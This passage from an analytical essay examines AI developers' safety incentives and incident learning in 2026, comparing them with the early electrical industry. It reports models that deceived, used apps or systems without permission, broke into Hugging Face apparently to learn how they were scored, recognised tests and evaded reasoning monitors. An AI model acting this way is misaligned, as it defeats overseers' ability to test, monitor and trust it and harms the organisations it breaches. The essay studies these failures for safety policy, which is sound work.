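Anthropic also reasonably claims that the promise did some good while it lasted. It says the policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous requests and encouraged competitors to write their own frameworks. Both effects came at a level of danger where the required safeguards were manageable. Anthropic dropped the promise when it faced the prospect of much more burdensome ones.

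### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's conduct in the summer and autumn of 2026 fits the safeguard game less well. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. No law required this, and its competitors did not promise to wait.

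The pause slowed OpenAI's research less than one might expect. On 7 August, the company found early evidence that its Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities, and it restricted work on them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the computing power allotted to reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent for Astra-class models but rose by 17 per cent for other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Restricting one model is less of a burden on a developer than it looks, because the chips can be used for other models, but for the same reason it may do little to slow the developer down.

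On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without asking for directions. If OpenAI had expected to gain by releasing whatever its competitors would release, it should have released the model anyway.

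OpenAI may have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it had fairly little to lose. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation. It already had a new flagship to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A company that has fallen behind and has nothing else ready loses more by shelving a model.

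The faults would also have bothered customers. The new model was supposed to be better at working without human help, and few businesses want an unsupervised agent that deceives them or uses software without permission. It is much less clear what OpenAI would do with a model that served nearly all its customers well but helped a few people make weapons.

OpenAI has shown that a dangerous capability alone will not stop it from releasing a model. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated as a "critical" cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI released it with safeguards. It then withheld the successor because of how that model behaved. Distinguishing between capability and behavior could be sensible, since a capable model that follows instructions is easier to control, but it relies on the safeguards working.

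### Customers, staff and reputation

A reward for safety has the same effect in the safeguard game as a penalty for carelessness. If adopting the safeguard brings a developer customers, staff or goodwill worth more than 1, the developer will adopt it even if its competitor doesn't.

Some evidence suggests that such rewards matter. In early September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links this to employees' resignations, warnings from former researchers and the disclosures about escaped agents. Days later, Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). A company can talk about restraint without giving anything up, but the resignations were a real loss to OpenAI because experienced researchers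 are scarce and may go to a competitor.

Customers can reward only the safety practices they notice, and they seldom notice how a developer monitors its training runs. A developer can therefore get some of the reward by announcing a safeguard, even if it runs the safeguard badly. Staff are better informed and can press a company over safeguards that customers don't see. Anthropic's policy gives its staff some protection by letting them report violations anonymously and ruling out non-disparagement agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns.

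But staff pressure can weaken over time. Safety researchers at several developers have resigned publicly, saying that their employers put products ahead of safety. Each resignation embarrasses the company but also removes someone who would have objected the next time.

### What failures can reveal

AI developers that want to adopt the better safety practice still have to find out which one it is. The electrical industry learned a lot from its failures. Electrical fires and deaths were easy to notice, they happened often enough for insurers to count them, and each accident did limited damage. People argued about the causes, but investigators could usually examine the wire and soon test their explanation against another accident.

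AI failures were also frequent in 2026, and most did limited damage. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). No one died in the best-known case, the Hugging Face break-in.

A bigger difference is that AI incidents are harder for outsiders to see. Thousands of people watched the lineman John Feeks die, whereas outsiders usually learn of an AI incident only if the developer notices and reports it. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Sometimes the developer isn't monitoring the model either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had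 not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models reached real organisations during tests. But published incidents are a poor guide to which developer is safer, because developers may notice different shares of their incidents. If one developer has 20 incidents and notices 90 per cent of them, it can report 18. If another has 40 and notices 25 per cent, it can report only 10, so it will look safer despite having twice as many incidents. New incident-reporting laws will help when developers keep quiet about problems they have noticed, but not when they fail to notice them.

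It is also hard to learn which safeguard works. After July, OpenAI isolated its test systems more strictly, monitored more of its models and trained them harder to behave honestly. If it has found fewer incidents since then, any of these changes could be the reason, or it may not have discovered the latest incidents yet.

Failures show that a safeguard is inadequate more reliably than the absence of failures shows that it works. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the main technical lesson of the break-in was that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. One escape was enough to establish this, but no number of months without an incident would prove that isolation and monitoring together are sufficient.

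California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026). The allegation is unproven, although OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". If the state wins, the judgment could act as the penalty in the safeguard game, at least for accidents that people can trace to a developer.

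The case could also produce better evidence than the company's own reports. A court can order OpenAI to hand over documents and can hear experts from both sides. Nobody had that power over Harold Brown's animal tests or Westinghouse's reply to them. But a lawsuit also gives developers a reason to write less down, because a plaintiff can more easily argue that the harm was foreseeable if the company has published a warning about its own models.

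### Why AI tests are harder to trust than voltage tests

AI models are harder to test reliably than electrical wiring. Two competent inspectors will get nearly the same reading from a voltmeter, and a wire that passes this year will be much the same next year. Competent evaluators can reach different results on the same AI model, which may also change within a year or behave better while it is being tested.

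AI models change too quickly for slow tests to keep up. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not prove that the risk is high, because knowing about biology is different from being able to make a weapon. The obvious remedy is to test whether people do better in a laboratory with AI help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues gave laboratory tasks to 153 novices and found that AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed the core set. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time they published the results in February 2026. Anthropic says the studies it has supported have the same problem.

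Some judgements cannot rest on a single measurement. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. For example, a model might misuse its access on 5 per cent of ordinary tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will measure a misuse rate of 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

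Models' ability to recognise tests is already a practical problem. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of their tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's policy does not guarantee that its safeguards against sabotage by a model will remain sufficient, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

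Other harms are too rare for testers to catch reliably. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Customers who give it a million tasks daily will see the problem about 100 times a day. If a harm could kill millions of people, nobody can wait for enough cases to estimate its rate.

Years without a disaster can mislead people about how safe a practice is. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals on earlier flights. Because those shuttles came back safely, managers gradually came to treat the erosion as acceptable. By the night before the launch, the engineers who wanted to delay it had to prove it was unsafe,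 when the managers should have had to prove it was safe. Barkett and colleagues see the same pattern when a developer treats each model released without a catastrophe as evidence that the next one will be safe.

Their comparison explains how a careful organisation can fail, but not how often this happens. They chose three disasters with detailed records (the others are the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes), so the comparison leaves out organisations that drifted in the same way without a disaster.

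### What incident reports and outside investigators can teach

Developers can still learn from failures, because most are not catastrophes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. A developer could share tests like these with its competitors, and a test drawn from real work may be harder for a model to recognise as a test than an invented one.

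A developer can also open its reasoning to criticism by writing a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Pistillo proposed in 2025 that developers write one at each milestone and revise their frameworks when it exposes a weakness. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper recommends requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. But a written argument lets outsiders identify which assumption an incident has disproved.

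Outsiders are more likely to find an assumption that a company would prefer not to examine. Barkett and colleagues recommend a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of the airline industry and its regulator, and publishes its findings in full. They also want evaluators who do not depend on developers for money or access, a standard that the current assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI do not meet.

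An investigating body would have many near-misses to study, but it could not assume that small accidents and large ones have the same causes. Electrical inspectors learned about large losses from small ones because bad insulation could kill one lineman or burn down a block. But an AI agent that exceeds its instructions to finish a task may have little in common with one that deliberately hides a long-term plan.

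An investigation can find a cause without a large sample. METR concluded that the agents' main motive for breaking into Hugging Face seemed to be to learn how their evaluation was scored. Other developers score their models too, so they can look for the same motive in their own agents without knowing how often such break-ins happen or which company has better safeguards.
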